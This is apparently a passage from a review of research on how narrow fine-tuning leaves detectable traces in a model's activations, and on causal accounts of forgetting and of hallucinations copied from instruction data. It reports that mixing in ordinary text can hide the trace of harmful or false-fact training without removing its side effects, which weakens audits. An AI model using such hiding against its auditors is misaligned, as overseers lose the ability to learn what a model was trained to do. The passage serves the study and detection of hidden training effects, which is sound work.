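The researchers applied the method to 33 models with narrow training. Of these, 20 had learnt false facts from invented documents, six had learnt to give harmful advice, six had learnt to play a word-guessing game, and one had learnt a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Depending on the type of model, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

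As a check, Minder and colleagues added a multiple of the average difference to each fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 ordinary requests. This steering made the answers resemble the training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the financial model wrote about tripling risk for higher returns.

The steering check shows that the difference is enough to bring out the subject of the training, but not that the model relies on it in normal use. The researchers tested this separately by removing it. If u is the average difference scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation of the fine-tuned model with

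$$\tilde h=h^{\text{tuned}}-u\,u^{\top}\bigl(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}}\bigr)$$

The intervention resets the activation to the base model's value along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Across three small models, this reset made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its own training data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting. The Gemma result on ordinary text was unclear because resetting any direction tended to disrupt that model. All these tests measured how well the model predicted text. Resetting the same direction and counting harmful answers would show whether the trace also produces a side effect.

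The traces helped GPT-5 work out what a model had been trained on. When GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers, and could send five prompts to each pair of models, it identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the traces, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues warn that this success may not carry over to realistic training. Chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the narrow data also removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 samples of web text to 40,000 training documents about false facts weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the aim of the fine-tuning. In the Llama model, the trace fell to the background level after the smallest addition, but the model also learnt the false facts less well, which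 may explain part of the drop.

A missing trace is poor evidence that fine-tuning had no side effects. Chat tuning changes behaviour a lot, and most commercial training data are more varied than the datasets in this study. The researchers say they aren't sure that mixing in other text solves every problem with narrow training. A developer who adds other text to a narrow dataset still has to test the model's behaviour, because the text may hide the trace without removing the side effect.

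### Two earlier causal accounts

Researchers were describing the mechanisms of fine-tuning in causal terms before these methods existed. In 2023, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Commonsense Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models via Causal Inference*, described forgetting as the disappearance of the causal effect of the pretraining data. They define this effect as the difference between the prediction of a model that had pretraining before fine-tuning and the prediction of one that started from random weights:

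$$\text{Effect}=\Pr(\hat y\mid \text{pretraining, then fine-tuning})-\Pr(\hat y\mid \text{fine-tuning only})$$

In their causal graph, the new data determine the fine-tuned model's internal features, which determine its predictions. The pretraining data influence only the old model's features. No path leads from the pretraining data to the fine-tuned model's predictions, so they have no effect on those predictions, and the model has forgotten everything it learned in pretraining.

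This conclusion depends on an assumption that Zheng and colleagues give in a footnote. Their graph ignores that fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, on the grounds that the influence of the starting point fades during training. If it faded completely, pretraining would be useless for any model that was later fine-tuned. They acknowledge that real models forget only part of what they learned in pretraining, because fine-tuning is short and makes small changes. The graph is better understood as the limit that very long fine-tuning might approach.

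The proposed remedy, causal effect tuning, is meant to restore the missing path. For each training question, it finds up to five others with the same or nearly the same answer, such as several questions whose answer is "airplane". The model is then trained to give the right answer both when it sees the original question and when one of the others replaces it. The idea is that questions with the same answer draw on the same knowledge from pretraining, so training on them together should preserve that knowledge.

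The method raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on all the commonsense tests. On QASC, it rose from 54.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 57.6%. But using random questions instead of related ones gave 55.8%, so about half of that gain didn't depend on shared knowledge. On two other tests, random questions helped very little or did harm, which fits the explanation better. All these tests measure success at the new task, so the results are only indirect evidence that the model kept what it had learnt in pretraining.

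In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found that when instruction-tuned Llama 2 models made something up, the wrong words often came from fine-tuning examples about a similar concept. When asked for the longest and shortest words in English, one model repeated wording from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

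Human experts marked phrases in the models' answers that were false or unhelpful. A text search found about 72% of the marked phrases in the instruction data. The researchers also gave the base model the same instruction and the same answer up to each word, and checked whether it would have produced that word next. For about 89% of the words in the marked phrases, it would have produced a different one. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed the choice of words, because the base and fine-tuned models had the same preceding text.

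The link to particular training examples is less certain. The experts read the examples that contained the borrowed phrases and judged whether the relation was causal. They judged that it was for 87% of 1,000 phrases when fine-tuning had changed all the weights, but for 13.9% of 500 phrases when it had used low-rank adapters. Given this gap, most of the matches were probably not coincidences, since the experts could presumably have found chance resemblances just as easily in both cases.

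But such a judgement can't show what the model would have written without the example. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to identify the source of an error by comparing words or meanings. Editing the data and retraining, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, would be a stronger test. Here that would mean removing the basketball and atom examples and checking whether the borrowed words disappeared.
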